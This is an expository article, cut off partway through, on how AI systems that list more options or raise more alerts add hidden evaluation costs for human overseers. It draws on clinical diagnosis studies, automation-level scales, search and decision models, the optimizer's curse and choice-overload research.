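# Hidden costs when AI expands the options a human overseer must evaluate

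## Human oversight and the options an AI system puts before people

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, a person approves, rejects, corrects or chooses among an AI system's outputs and is responsible for the result. This person, the overseer, may be a doctor reviewing a list of possible diagnoses or a programmer deciding whether to accept code changes. The option set is everything the system gives the overseer to evaluate. A larger option set is more likely to contain the right answer but takes more work to evaluate.

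*Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* (Hausmann, Zulian and colleagues, 2016) illustrates that work with a case from the emergency department of the University Hospital Zurich, logged in 46 steps. An 18-year-old man came in after four days of fever and abdominal pain. The resident, a doctor still in specialist training, first suspected viral gastroenteritis or a lung infection, then added a vascular problem on hearing that the patient's extremities had been cold a couple of days earlier. The resident dropped the vascular problem at step 37, before either of the two physical examinations in the log, but kept the lung infection open until the laboratory analysis at step 44, and then settled on gastroenteritis. The three suspected diagnoses were close to the average of 3.2 across 55 cases and 11 residents in the department.

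Now suppose an AI system had shown the same resident ten possible diagnoses. More than 1,400 medical facilities in Japan have adopted one such system, AI Monshin. It asks the patient about 20 questions on a tablet in the waiting room, then gives the doctor a ten-entry differential diagnosis, which is the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms before tests narrow it down. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes how it works. Doctors also use general chatbots to make such lists. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a qualitative study of general practice trainees in Germany, the trainees reported this use of AI most often.

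If the resident's own three ideas are among the ten diagnoses, seven are new, and one of those may be correct. That matters because a doctor rarely tests for a condition that never came to mind. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* cites evidence that family doctors may miss cancers they do not consider early on. But someone now has to deal with each of the seven. If appendicitis is on the list, the resident must press on the abdomen again, order an ultrasound scan, or have a reason for doing neither. The laboratory, the radiologist and the patient share this work, and history-taking alone already took 18 minutes on average in the Zurich cases.

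### What an overseer does with an option

An overseer has to read each option, check it, compare it with the others, and act on it or dismiss it. As the number of options increases, the work does not grow at the same rate for all four steps.

Reading time grows in proportion to the number of options. Each option is usually quick to read, taking a few seconds for the name of a disease, though a 400-line code change takes much longer. Checking means finding out whether the option is correct or safe, and the time, money and attention this takes is its verification cost. The total verification cost also rises with every option that isn't ruled out on reading, but by uneven amounts. In the Zurich log, for example, a single question can rule out some entries, while others need a scan.

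The number of comparisons can grow faster than the number of options. Three options form three pairs and ten form 45, so an overseer who compared every pair would have fifteen times the work. Hardly anyone does this. Comparing each new option only with the best one so far takes two comparisons for three options and nine for ten, but sometimes leads the overseer to discard an option too early. The patient gets one final diagnosis however long the list is, but the number of dismissed options rises from two to nine, and the overseer answers for each dismissal. In half of the cases, the Zurich residents ruled out suspected diagnoses only once they rated them "practically impossible".

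Of the four, checking has attracted the most attention from theorists of AI, because producing an option has become so much cheaper than verifying one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this gap as two cost curves. The cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. The cost of verifying the result rises with the delay before anyone learns whether it was right, and with the wages of the few experts able to judge it. In the model, firms deploy AI anyway without verification, and hidden risks accumulate. The paper also suggests that chatbots and image generators succeeded early because users can tell almost at once, and at almost no cost, whether the output is good enough. The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure what firms do, but the gap it models is what matters for an overseer. *Epistemic Throughput* (2026) uses information theory to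 reach a similar position. A search tool can easily find many plausible sources and an AI agent can easily run many queries, but only a few of the results can be examined closely.

In return for the extra work, the overseer gets coverage, the probability that the right option is anywhere in the list rather than only in first place. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review of AI in oral and maxillofacial pathology, includes a comparison in which ChatGPT-4, a model since superseded several times, listed the correct diagnosis in 80.18% of outputs and put it first in 61.80%. In roughly one case in five, then, someone who read only the first entry would have missed a correct diagnosis further down the list. The gap was much smaller for the human specialists in that comparison, 86.64% against 82.28%, so reading past their first choice would have gained little.

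*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports on 102,059 virtual primary care visits. The clinician's diagnosis appeared in the AI system's list 84.2% of the time and matched its first entry 60.9% of the time. These numbers resemble the pathology figures, but they are weaker evidence because they measure how often the list included the clinician's diagnosis, not how often it included the correct one. Nobody independently established what was wrong with each patient. The clinicians also had access to the list when they made their diagnoses, so some of the agreement may be due to its influence.

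Anchoring and automation bias can both affect how an overseer evaluates options from an AI system. Anchoring is the influence of the first value or suggestion a person sees on their later judgment, and it can come from a colleague's guess as well as from a machine. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs, or missing what the machine did not mention. A doctor who carefully reviews an AI system's ten suggested diagnoses but never asks about an eleventh also shows automation bias. A long list may make this more likely because it looks thorough.

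### Lists and queues

An AI system can expand the option set in two ways. It can offer more alternatives for one decision, which makes a longer list. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a talk title may get twenty but needs only one. The system can also produce more items that each need their own decision, which makes a longer queue. If a doorbell camera sends its owner forty motion notices a day, the owner has to check each one, since any of them might show a burglar.

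The overseer's four steps of reading, comparing, checking and deciding apply differently to a list and a queue. In a list, much of the work is comparison, and a single choice ends it. An overseer who stops at the fourth of twenty titles may have missed a better one but still has a title. In a queue there is often nothing to compare, because the notice at 9:40 has no bearing on the notice at 11:15. The overseer has to read, check and decide on every item, and an item that nobody checks either waits or goes through unexamined, however well the other thirty-nine were handled.

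Lists and queues also tire people in different ways. A list is read once, and it is difficult because several entries look good at the same time. A queue is difficult because it is repetitive, especially when most items are false positives, which are alerts or results that point to something that is not there. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings as they become more numerous and repetitive. When the repeated item is a request for permission, such as a coding agent asking whether it may run a command, this decline is called approval fatigue. Neither has an obvious counterpart when someone reads a single list of ten diagnoses. Anchoring on the first entry matters a great deal in a ranked list, but it is harder to see how it applies to a queue of unrelated alerts.

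For these reasons, a finding about lists does not automatically hold for queues, or the reverse. Even if doctors choose as well from ten diagnoses as from three, a nurse may not handle ten alarms an hour as well as three. List length is also easier to study, because researchers can show one group three entries and another group ten while keeping everything else the same. Queues mostly grow in workplaces, where a ward with more alerts also tends to have sicker patients and busier nurses. A study that finds more missed alerts on such a ward has found the effect of a heavy workload, of which the number of alerts is only one part. Studies that varied only the number of alerts are rarer and support stronger conclusions.

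The literature does not always distinguish lists of options from queues of items to review. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, use the term "cognitive abundance overload" for an excess of plausible options, intermediate outputs and recommendations, which covers both. They expect the overload to cause confusion or an inability to decide, but acknowledge that the causal paths in their framework still need testing. They are right that lists and queues often occur together. A doctor with 20 patients in a morning and ten suggested diagnoses for each has a queue of 20 lists, with 200 entries in total. Where several AI agents work in a chain, each agent's output becomes the next one's input, so items that look separate in the queue may share the same mistake.

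### Levels of automation and the appeal of the long list

The idea that a choice among many options keeps a person in control is older than current AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) gave an influential formulation of it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Its ten-level scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in the form most later authors use, given here in simplified words.

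| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
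| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

A system that offers every alternative is at level 2 of the scale, and one that suggests a single option is at level 4. At level 2 the person still makes the whole choice, whereas at level 4 the computer has made a choice and the person can follow it or look for another. A designer who wants to preserve human control and has only this scale as a guide will replace a single suggestion with a list, and a short list with a full one.

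Others reached the same conclusion about higher-stakes decisions. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted the levels for governments discussing autonomous weapons. He rates a program as unacceptable if it selects one target and waits for a human to approve it, but says a program that lists targets for a human to choose from "could be acceptable". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes a similar preference in American medical regulation. Guidance from 2022 favored software that gave a list of options over software that gave a single output, but a revision in January 2026 removed that wording.

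Sharkey's rating depends on the operator having the time and freedom from distraction to deliberate on the listed targets, which the scale does not measure. He finds a ranked list particularly problematic, since an operator without that time will tend to take whatever is at the top. When this happens, a system still rated level 2 works in practice much like a level 5 system, because the computer's first choice goes ahead with only nominal human approval.

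The ten levels specify who chooses and who acts, but not how long the person has or how much work it takes to find out whether an alternative is any good. They describe the number of alternatives only as "complete", "a few" or "one", so three alternatives and three hundred can both be a complete set. These omissions presumably mattered little for a pilot steering a manipulator arm on the seabed, since the possible movements were few and the pilot could judge them by eye. They matter more for ten diagnoses that each need a different test. It would also be wrong to call an AI system's top ten "complete", because it is a selection, closer to level 3, and the overseer still has to consider what the system left out.

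The 2000 revision fixed part of this problem. Parasuraman and colleagues divided automation into four functions (acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out) and gave each function its own level. AI Monshin is highly automated in acquiring information, because the tablet questions the patient, and fairly automated in analysis. It is much less automated in selecting the decision, and not at all in carrying it out. Separating the functions makes it clear that a doctor who chooses freely among ten diagnoses may be relying on a patient history that a machine collected. Parasuraman and colleagues also asked designers to examine how each design affects the operator's mental workload. They therefore recognized that evaluating options takes effort, but they treated this as a separate test of the design, and the levels themselves, which are what people remember,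 do not reflect it.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the remark as part of a broader objection that a single line from human control to computer automation implies that more of one must mean less of the other. He proposes two separate axes, so that a design can score high on both, as a modern camera arguably does. Ward (2023), in *Choice, Uncertainty, and Decision Superiority*, addresses the overseer's problem more directly. He argues that some builders of decision aids have mistaken a machine's superiority at processing information for a reason to give people more courses of action than they could have produced alone, whatever the context. In his view, human attention is the scarce resource that the aid should protect. On that view, a list of ten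 options can leave the resident in Zurich formally in charge and still be a poor aid, if checking the seven additions uses up the time needed to check the first three.

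## When one more option is worth checking

Whether a resident should check an eighth diagnosis depends on how likely it is to be right, how much time and effort the check takes, and how valuable it would be to find the right answer. Hauser and Wernerfelt (1990), in *An Evaluation Cost Model of Consideration Sets*, analyzed a similar trade-off among shoppers, who seriously consider only some of the brands on sale. They argue that this can be rational, because each further brand improves the best available choice a little but also makes deciding take more effort. An overseer reviewing an AI system's list faces the same trade-off, but someone else has usually decided how long the list is.

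### The marginal rule

Suppose an AI system ranks its options by their probabilities of being right, p1, p2, and so on, and at most one option is right. Coverage is the running sum of these probabilities. Checking each option takes effort c, and finding the right one is worth B, in the same unit as c.

Take first an overseer with perfect attention, who checks every option on the list and always recognizes the right one. Adding option k raises the expected benefit by pk × B and raises the cost by c, so the option is worth showing only if

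pk × B > c.

This marginal rule applies only to the new option. Judging a list as a whole can be misleading. If ten options have a coverage of .95, B is 100 and c is 1, the list yields 95 at a cost of 10. It looks well worth checking, even if the last few options contribute nothing.

The table below gives an invented example with those values of B and c. The second column gives the probability of each entry, and the other columns describe the list that ends with that entry. The last three columns are for an overseer with imperfect attention.

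| Entry | Probability | Coverage | Recognition | Chance of success | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .50 | .50 | 1.000 | .500 | 49.0 |
| 2 | .20 | .70 | .980 | .686 | 66.6 |
| 3 | .10 | .80 | .960 | .768 | 73.8 |
| 4 | .05 | .85 | .941 | .800 | 76.0 |
| 5 | .03 | .88 | .922 | .812 | 76.2 |
| 6 | .02 | .90 | .904 | .814 | 75.4 |
| 7 | .02 | .92 | .886 | .815 | 74.5 |
| 8 | .01 | .93 | .868 | .807 | 72.7 |
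| 9 | .01 | .94 | .851 | .800 | 71.0 |
| 10 | .01 | .95 | .834 | .792 | 69.2 |

With perfect attention, the first seven entries pass the test. The seventh has an expected benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. The last three each have an expected benefit of 1, so the overseer breaks even on them.

The rule includes the effort of checking every entry on the list. That suits an overseer who must justify each dismissal and so has to check all ten, even if the first is right. Someone who can work down the list and stop at the right answer checks the eighth entry only if the first seven were all wrong, which happens 8% of the time. In those cases, the chance that the eighth entry is right rises from one in a hundred to one in eight, so checking it is clearly worthwhile. The same holds for the ninth and tenth. A list of ten may therefore suit a mechanic looking for the one fault that stops a car from starting,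 but be too long for a doctor who has to document why each diagnosis was ruled out.

Stopping early is only safe if the check is reliable. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, gives a rule for when one more attempt is worthwhile if the checker makes mistakes and stops at the first option that passes. In his invented example, each option has a 20% chance of being right, and the checker accepts 90% of right options and 5% of wrong ones. Accepting a right answer gains 1 and accepting a wrong one loses 5. One more attempt then gains .2 × .9 × 1 = .18 on average and loses .8 × .05 × 5 = .20, so it does harm even if generating and checking the option took no resources. Since the sum is the same at every attempt, the best number of attempts is zero. Wrong acceptances matter most at the bottom of a list. If the same checker examines a single option with a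 1% chance of being right, a wrong acceptance is over five times as likely as a right one.

The cost of checking also differs between options. In the classic treatment, Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), a searcher pays a fee to inspect each alternative. The best strategy is to give each alternative a reservation price, inspect the highest-priced one first, and stop once the best find so far is worth at least as much as every remaining price. If an option costs c to inspect and is worth B with probability p and nothing otherwise, its reservation price is B − c/p, which is above zero exactly when p × B exceeds c. With B at 100, a diagnosis that has a probability of .20 and costs 5 to check gets a price of 75. One that has a probability of .10 and costs 1 to check gets 90, so it should be checked first even though it is less likely. Weitzman assumed that the alternatives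 are independent, which competing diagnoses are not, but the order in this example stays the same if only one of the two can be right. Ranking a list by probability alone can therefore put the options in the wrong order for the person checking them.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, apply a similar idea to an assistant that makes one proposal at a time. In their model, a user is more likely to accept a proposal the more it would improve matters, and less likely the more it would change, since large changes take more effort to evaluate. A user may therefore be more likely to accept a small patch to a program than a sweeping rewrite, even if the rewrite is better. They also prove that an assistant learns most about what a user can evaluate from proposals the user will probably reject, but the user has to spend effort evaluating those proposals. They have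 tested the model only in simulations, without human users.

### When a longer list makes the right option harder to recognize

Overseers are unlikely to have perfect attention. Emadi splits the chance of success into two factors. The first is coverage, the probability that the right option is on the list. The second, here called recognition, is the probability of picking that option if it is on the list. A longer list can lower the chance of success only if recognition falls as the list grows.

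The last three columns of the table assume that recognition is .98 to the power k − 1 for a list of k entries, so each added entry reduces it by 2% of its current value. A longer list is still more likely to include the right option, with coverage reaching .95 at ten entries. But the chance of success, which requires the overseer to end up with that option, peaks at about .815 with seven entries and falls to about .79 with ten.

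The reason is that a new entry affects recognition of all the others. The eighth entry has a 1% chance of being right, so with recognition at .868 it adds about .009 to the chance of success. But it also lowers recognition from .886 to .868 for the seven entries above it, which have a combined probability of .92, and this reduces the chance of success by about .016. Under this assumption, an eighth entry would need about a 1.9% chance of being right to offset this loss, even if checking it took no time or effort.

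Once checking each entry subtracts 1 from the benefit, the best list length falls to five entries, with a net benefit of 76.2. Four entries would do nearly as well, at 76.0. Ten entries would lower the net benefit by about 7 and two would lower it by almost 10, so in this example listing five entries too many does less harm than listing three too few.

Under a different assumption about recognition, coverage would still rise, because it doesn't depend on what the overseer does. The minimum test for an entry that doesn't help the overseer recognize the others would still be that pk × B exceeds c. The peak at seven and the best length of five both come from the assumed 2%, so the next table repeats the calculation for other rates.

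| Fall in recognition per added entry | Length with the highest chance of success | Length with the highest net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7 to 10 (tied) |
| 1% | 10 | 7 |
| 2% | 7 | 5 |
| 5% | 4 | 3 |

At 1%, there is no peak within the ten entries. The steady decline is also an assumption. Recognition might stay level until a list no longer fits on one screen and then drop, or it might improve at first because a second diagnosis gives the doctor something to compare with the first. Emadi also allows that recognition can improve or decline as the set grows. Experiments in which people chose from longer and shorter lists have had mixed results, so 2% is not an estimate of how people behave.

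*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) tested AI systems that recommend housing by asking them to find the cheapest of several listings that all met the user's requirements. The cheapest listing was always present, so coverage was complete and only recognition could fail. The share of responses that included it fell from 93.7% with ten listings to 53.5% with eighty. If each additional listing reduced the share by the same percentage, the reduction would be about 0.8% per listing, compared with 2% in the invented example. The decline was probably uneven, because the extra rent users would have paid rose steeply between ten and forty listings and then leveled off. A person reading rents off a screen may do better or worse, but the result shows that recognition can fall even when the right answer is unambiguous.

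If the weak point is recognizing a right option, money may be better spent on judging options than on producing them. In another of Emadi's invented examples, each option has a 20% chance of being right and costs 1 to generate, and the total budget is 12. A cheaper selection method costs 0.1 per option and picks a right option 65% of the time when there is one. A better method costs 0.8 per option and succeeds 95% of the time. With the cheaper method, the budget allows ten options, for a coverage of .893 and a chance of success of .580, which could not rise above .65 however many options were added. With the better method, the budget allows only six options and coverage drops to .738, but the chance of success rises to .701.

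Real lists can have longer and thinner tails than the ten probabilities in the table. *More Than Mimicking Reviewers* (2026) describes using a language model to generate possible criticisms of scientific papers before submission. Going from 256 to 512 distinct criticisms per paper raised coverage, weighted across the issues, from .692 to .849, but the last 128 added only nine issues. When the model generated criticisms independently, repetition reduced the number of issues found. With 512 criticisms per paper, independent generation found 80 of 178 issues, while a procedure that rejected near-duplicates and asked for replacements found 140. An overseer still has to read a reworded duplicate to discover that it adds nothing to coverage.

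### The optimizer's curse

In the examples so far, each option is either right or wrong. Often, though, options are only better or worse, and the overseer has to judge each by an imperfect estimate of its value, as with ten plans for reorganizing a hospital ward. In such cases, a longer list also distorts the overseer's expectations.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased (each is right on average). Selecting the highest estimate causes this, because an option can rank first by being good or by being overestimated, and usually both have helped.

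*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in two steps. The overseer chooses the option with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option. Its true value is no higher than the best option's. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option, whose estimation error averages zero.

Smith and Winkler first measured the effect in the worst case, where all the options are equally good and only the errors differ. The error in the winner's estimate is then the largest of n random errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, the expected maximum is 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The last figure is half the expected gap between the largest and smallest of a hundred draws, which *Calculating the expected range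 of normal samples* (2026) gives as 5.015. Growth slows sharply, so going from ten options to a hundred adds about as much as going from two to ten.

Usually the options do differ in value, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose the true values of an AI system's plans have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the overseer's judgments of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 8. The variances add (36 + 64 = 100), so the estimated values have a standard deviation of 10. On average, only 36% of any apparent lead is real.

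| Number of plans | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Apparent lead of the best-looking plan over the average | Real part | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 5.64 | 2.03 | 3.61 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 15.39 | 5.54 | 9.85 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 25.08 | 9.03 | 16.05 |

The real part keeps growing, so looking at more plans still leads to a better one. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the person choosing isn't making bad decisions, only overestimating the result. But the overestimate can lead to a bad decision later. Suppose the present arrangement on the ward is as good as the average plan, and any change would cause disruption equivalent to losing 10 points. The best of ten plans seems to be worth 15 points, so the change looks justified. In fact the plan is worth about 5.5, and the ward should have stayed as it was. With only two plans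 to consider, neither would normally have looked good enough to justify a change.

Better judgment also helps more than extra options here. Someone who assessed ten plans without error would find one 9.23 points better than average, slightly more than the 9.03 points from assessing a hundred plans with errors of this size.

The effect is smaller when one option stands out. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, compared with 0.85 if all three are equal. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, and the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper. Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 and 0.05 instead of 0.21, which made the effect seem to shrink much faster than it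 does as the options move apart.

The curse is also weaker when the options share errors. If the AI system overrates all ten ward plans because it has assumed too many nurses, the mistake raises every estimate equally and does not affect which plan ranks first. Smith and Winkler expect estimates for related options to share errors like this. That helps the overseer only partly, because all ten estimates are still too high.

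Their remedy is to treat each estimate with what they call disciplined skepticism and pull it back toward the average before choosing. The simplest version multiplies an option's lead by the share of the variation that is real. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving the instructions given to language models, uses this correction to discount the apparent gains of new instructions. For the ward plans the factor is .36. The correction lowers expectations without changing the ranking if the estimates are all equally noisy, but it can change the ranking if some are noisier than others. A plan with an apparent lead of 15 points and an error of 8 has a corrected lead of 15 × .36 = 5.4 points. A plan with an apparent lead of 10 and an error of 3 has a corrected lead of 10 × .80 = 8, so it is the better choice.

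Ben-Haim points out that the probabilities are hard to obtain. A hospital trying its first such plan can't look up how earlier ones did, as it could after fifty. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on whether the goal is to pick the best option or to estimate accurately how good the pick is.

Auctions provide some evidence from real decisions of a closely related effect, the winner's curse, in which the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value tends to win and overpay. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the average winning bid was $10.01. It also cites experiments in which groups of six or seven bidders lost money while groups of three or four made some. The second result is more relevant here because the number of competing estimates differed. But each bidder had a separate estimate and competed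 against others, so the result is an analogy for an overseer choosing from a list, not a test of that situation.

In AI, adding options can lower the quality of the one chosen, which is worse than disappointment. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n answers and returns the one that an automatic scorer rates highest. *Decision System Engineering* cites a finding that as n grows, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the returned answer peaks and then falls. Random errors like those in the ward example can't cause this fall, because there the true quality of the chosen option only rises as options are added. The fall requires a scorer whose errors get worse among the answers it rates highest, such as one that rewards confident language. An overseer who relies on that scorer's ranking would do better with fewer answers.

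### A model in which the assistant chooses the length

Someone also has to decide how many options to show. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a shopper and an AI assistant who both want to find the shopper a good product with little effort. The shopper can put that effort into describing what they want before seeing the list, or into searching through the list afterwards.

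A shopper's taste is a point on a sphere with d dimensions, each standing for a feature such as color or size. Every product is also a point on this sphere, and is worth more to the shopper the closer it is to their taste. The interaction has three stages.

1. The shopper sends a message about their taste. A more precise message costs more, in proportion to how much it changes the assistant's beliefs. The measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of expressing how far one probability distribution is from another.
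2. The assistant updates its beliefs and draws n products at random from them.
3. The shopper picks the best of the n, at a search cost proportional to the logarithm of n.

The assistant and the shopper choose how precise the message is and how many products to list, aiming to maximize the value of the chosen product minus the effort of communicating and searching. A vaguer message and a longer list work best when communicating takes more effort, while a more precise message and a shorter list work best when searching does. Similarly, a doctor who finds ten diagnoses too many might type in the patient's travel history before asking for fewer.

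Dong and colleagues find two regimes when products have many features. If sending a message takes little enough effort relative to searching, the shopper should send one and then choose from several products. If it takes more than a certain amount of effort, the shopper should just browse, as in window shopping. Combining the two methods helps most in a narrow range where a message takes somewhat less effort than a search. With a realistic number of features, a third regime appears, in which the shopper sends a precise message and gets a single product. This happens because products come in whole numbers, and looking at a second one can take more effort than it is worth. Dong and colleagues give the example of "deep research" tools that return a long report. Few people want to read three such reports, so it is better to write a careful request for one.

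The hybrid regime depends on the assistant drawing products directly from its beliefs. If it can instead deliberately favor what the shopper said, the hybrid regime disappears when products have many features. The best policy then relies entirely on either the message or the search, whichever takes less effort.

In the model, the best number of products to list is n = e^(αd), where d is the number of features and α depends on the two costs. Dong and colleagues give an example with 15 features and an α of 0.15, based on costs they consider plausible, and report a best list length of 15. The figures don't quite agree, because e^(0.15 × 15) is about 9.5, and a list of 15 would need an α of about 0.18. The discrepancy shows how sensitive the list length is to α. For a shopper who sends no message, α = ½ ln(½ + √(¼ + 1/s²)), where s is the search cost multiplied by the number of features. With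 15 features, the best list has 36 products if s is 1 and 4 if s is 2. Nobody is likely to know the cost of a person's attention to within a factor of two, so the model is a better guide to whether a list should be longer or shorter than to how long it should be.

Two of its assumptions favor long lists. The first is that the shopper always identifies the best product, however many there are. The second is that effort grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from one option to two adds as much effort as going from 50 to 100, and each additional option adds less than the one before. Dong and colleagues derive the logarithm from information theory, where the logarithm of n measures the uncertainty about which of n equally likely options is the best. This is the amount of information needed to name the best option, but obtaining that information may take much more work than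 the logarithm implies.

Logarithmic growth in effort is realistic if each step removes a large part of the list. Someone choosing among 16 laptops can halve the list by asking for a light one and halve it again by setting a price limit. Four such steps leave one laptop, and starting with 32 would take only one more step. Some medical questions work the same way. If a patient has never left the country, a doctor can rule out a whole group of tropical diseases at once.

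A logarithmic cost is too optimistic if every option needs its own check. An ultrasound scan for appendicitis provides little information about a lung infection, and running the tests on one code change doesn't show that the next one is safe. The cost then rises in proportion to n. Take the invented list of ten again, with perfect attention and a logarithmic cost set so that all ten entries together still cost 10. An eleventh entry with a probability of 0.5% would bring 0.5 and cost about 0.4, so it would be worth adding. A fiftieth would be worth adding even at a probability slightly below 0.1%. If each check costs 1, neither is worth adding, because any entry with a probability below 1% brings less than its check costs, wherever it is in the list. Dong and colleagues acknowledge in a remark on their assumptions that, if the search cost were proportional to n, lists of that size would remain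 the best choice only if the cost of each item shrank exponentially as features were added.

Checking ten diagnoses probably falls between the two, since only some of them can be ruled out together. A doctor must also answer for every diagnosis they dismiss, unlike the shopper in the model, who can ignore the products they didn't choose, so each diagnosis on the list adds fully to the doctor's responsibility.

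## Long lists, short lists and the quality of the choice

An overseer can also choose nothing on a list, which the models above leave out. Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, tested whether an extra option makes this more likely. They mailed medical scenarios to doctors, randomly assigning each doctor a version with two options or a version with the same two plus a third.

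### A second drug and the decision to prescribe neither

In the best-known scenario, 287 family doctors considered a patient with osteoarthritis and chronic hip pain who was due to see an orthopedic surgeon. Half of the doctors could also start the patient on one new drug, and the other half could start either of two similar drugs. Of the doctors with one drug available, 72% prescribed it, but only 53% of those with two available prescribed either.

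This is odd because a doctor who would have prescribed the first drug could still do so. The second drug should have drawn some prescriptions away from the first without making "no drug" more popular. Redelmeier and Shafir attribute the result to the difficulty of choosing between two nearly equal drugs. When neither is clearly better, a doctor can avoid having to find a reason for picking one by leaving the treatment as it is.

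They found similar shifts among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons and among 41 members of the Ontario parliament, although only 32% of the politicians they approached replied. Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions* describes the politicians' scenario, a decision about closing a hospital. Politicians who had a second hospital to consider were more likely to close neither. As a simple precaution, Redelmeier suggested naming the second-best option after choosing and verifying that the first is better.

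Later tests with doctors have not confirmed the effect. Roswarski's *Human decision-making in medicine* tested the osteoarthritis scenario on 190 physicians and found no difference between offering one drug and offering two. In November 2025, *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, by Altinger, Maher and colleagues, reported the opposite effect. The study gave 402 American doctors two scenarios each. In an updated version of the osteoarthritis scenario, 57.5% added a drug when only one was available, and 67.8% did so when they could choose between two. In the other scenario, an alert suggested replacing an opioid for back pain with an anti-inflammatory drug. The share of doctors who switched was 30.5% when the alert named one drug and 56.4% when it named two, three or four.

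The results don't fit the pattern expected from careless answers. A doctor who clicked at random would switch 50% of the time with one alternative on offer, and 67%, 75% and 80% of the time with two, three and four. The actual shares for two, three and four alternatives were 55.2%, 58.8% and 55.2%. Altinger and colleagues suggest that doctors mentally group the drugs, and that several drugs of one type may look like a recommendation for that type.

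The newer trial is the better guide to what doctors do now. It was preregistered, matched the drugs for risks and benefits, and covered two decisions. But women made up 58% of one group and 41% of the other, a wide gap for random assignment, and the trial excluded 49 responses after randomization because respondents rushed or failed attention checks. The paper also misquotes the 1995 percentages, though a blog post by one of its co-authors, *More options, more action* (Collins, 2025), gives them correctly. All these studies measured whether doctors acted, not whether they chose well.

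### The dispute over choice overload

The 1995 result belongs to a larger literature on choice overload, the idea that more options can make people less willing to choose or less satisfied with what they chose. Most of this research is about consumers. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants, and found an average effect of "virtually zero". Results varied considerably between experiments, with a larger choice putting people off in some and helping in others. The researchers could not identify any condition that was enough to produce overload.

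Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) came to a different conclusion by asking when overload occurs. They identified four factors that make it more likely: a difficult decision task, a complex set of options, uncertainty about one's preferences, and a wish to minimize effort. Once they took these into account, the overall effect of the number of options was significant.

The two findings are partly compatible. If more options cut sales by a tenth in half of the experiments and raised them by a tenth in the other half, the average effect would be zero even though the number of options mattered every time. But the 2015 analysis covered 53 experiments from 21 published articles, according to Research Live's *New frontiers*, whereas the 2010 analysis included unpublished experiments. Experiments that find no effect are harder to publish, so an analysis of published work alone may exaggerate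 the effect.

Some of Chernev and colleagues' conditions fit an overseer well. A resident with ten possible diagnoses, several of them unfamiliar, faces a difficult task and a complex set of options. There is also some evidence about accountability, but it is mixed. In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd tested several possible causes of overload in three studies with 598 participants. Most of the experiments showed no overload. Where it did appear, according to a summary by the British Psychological Society, the only factor that increased it was having to justify the choice. Overseers routinely have to justify theirs. But Roswarski found that supervising medical students, which presumably involves a good deal of justifying, affected doctors' choices, and a later article suggested that it may protect them from the bias.

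These experiments can't show whether a longer list leads to more mistakes, because a shopper's choice of chocolate has no right answer. Measuring mistakes requires a task that has right answers, such as labeling photographs.

### How a prediction set is built

A prediction set is a list of possible answers whose length depends on how uncertain the model is, unlike a fixed list of ten suggestions. It contains the right answer at a chosen average rate. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method needs a trained model and some correctly labeled examples that were not used to train it.

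Suppose a wildlife researcher wants sets of candidate animals that include the right one 90% of the time, and has 19 labeled photographs to calibrate them.

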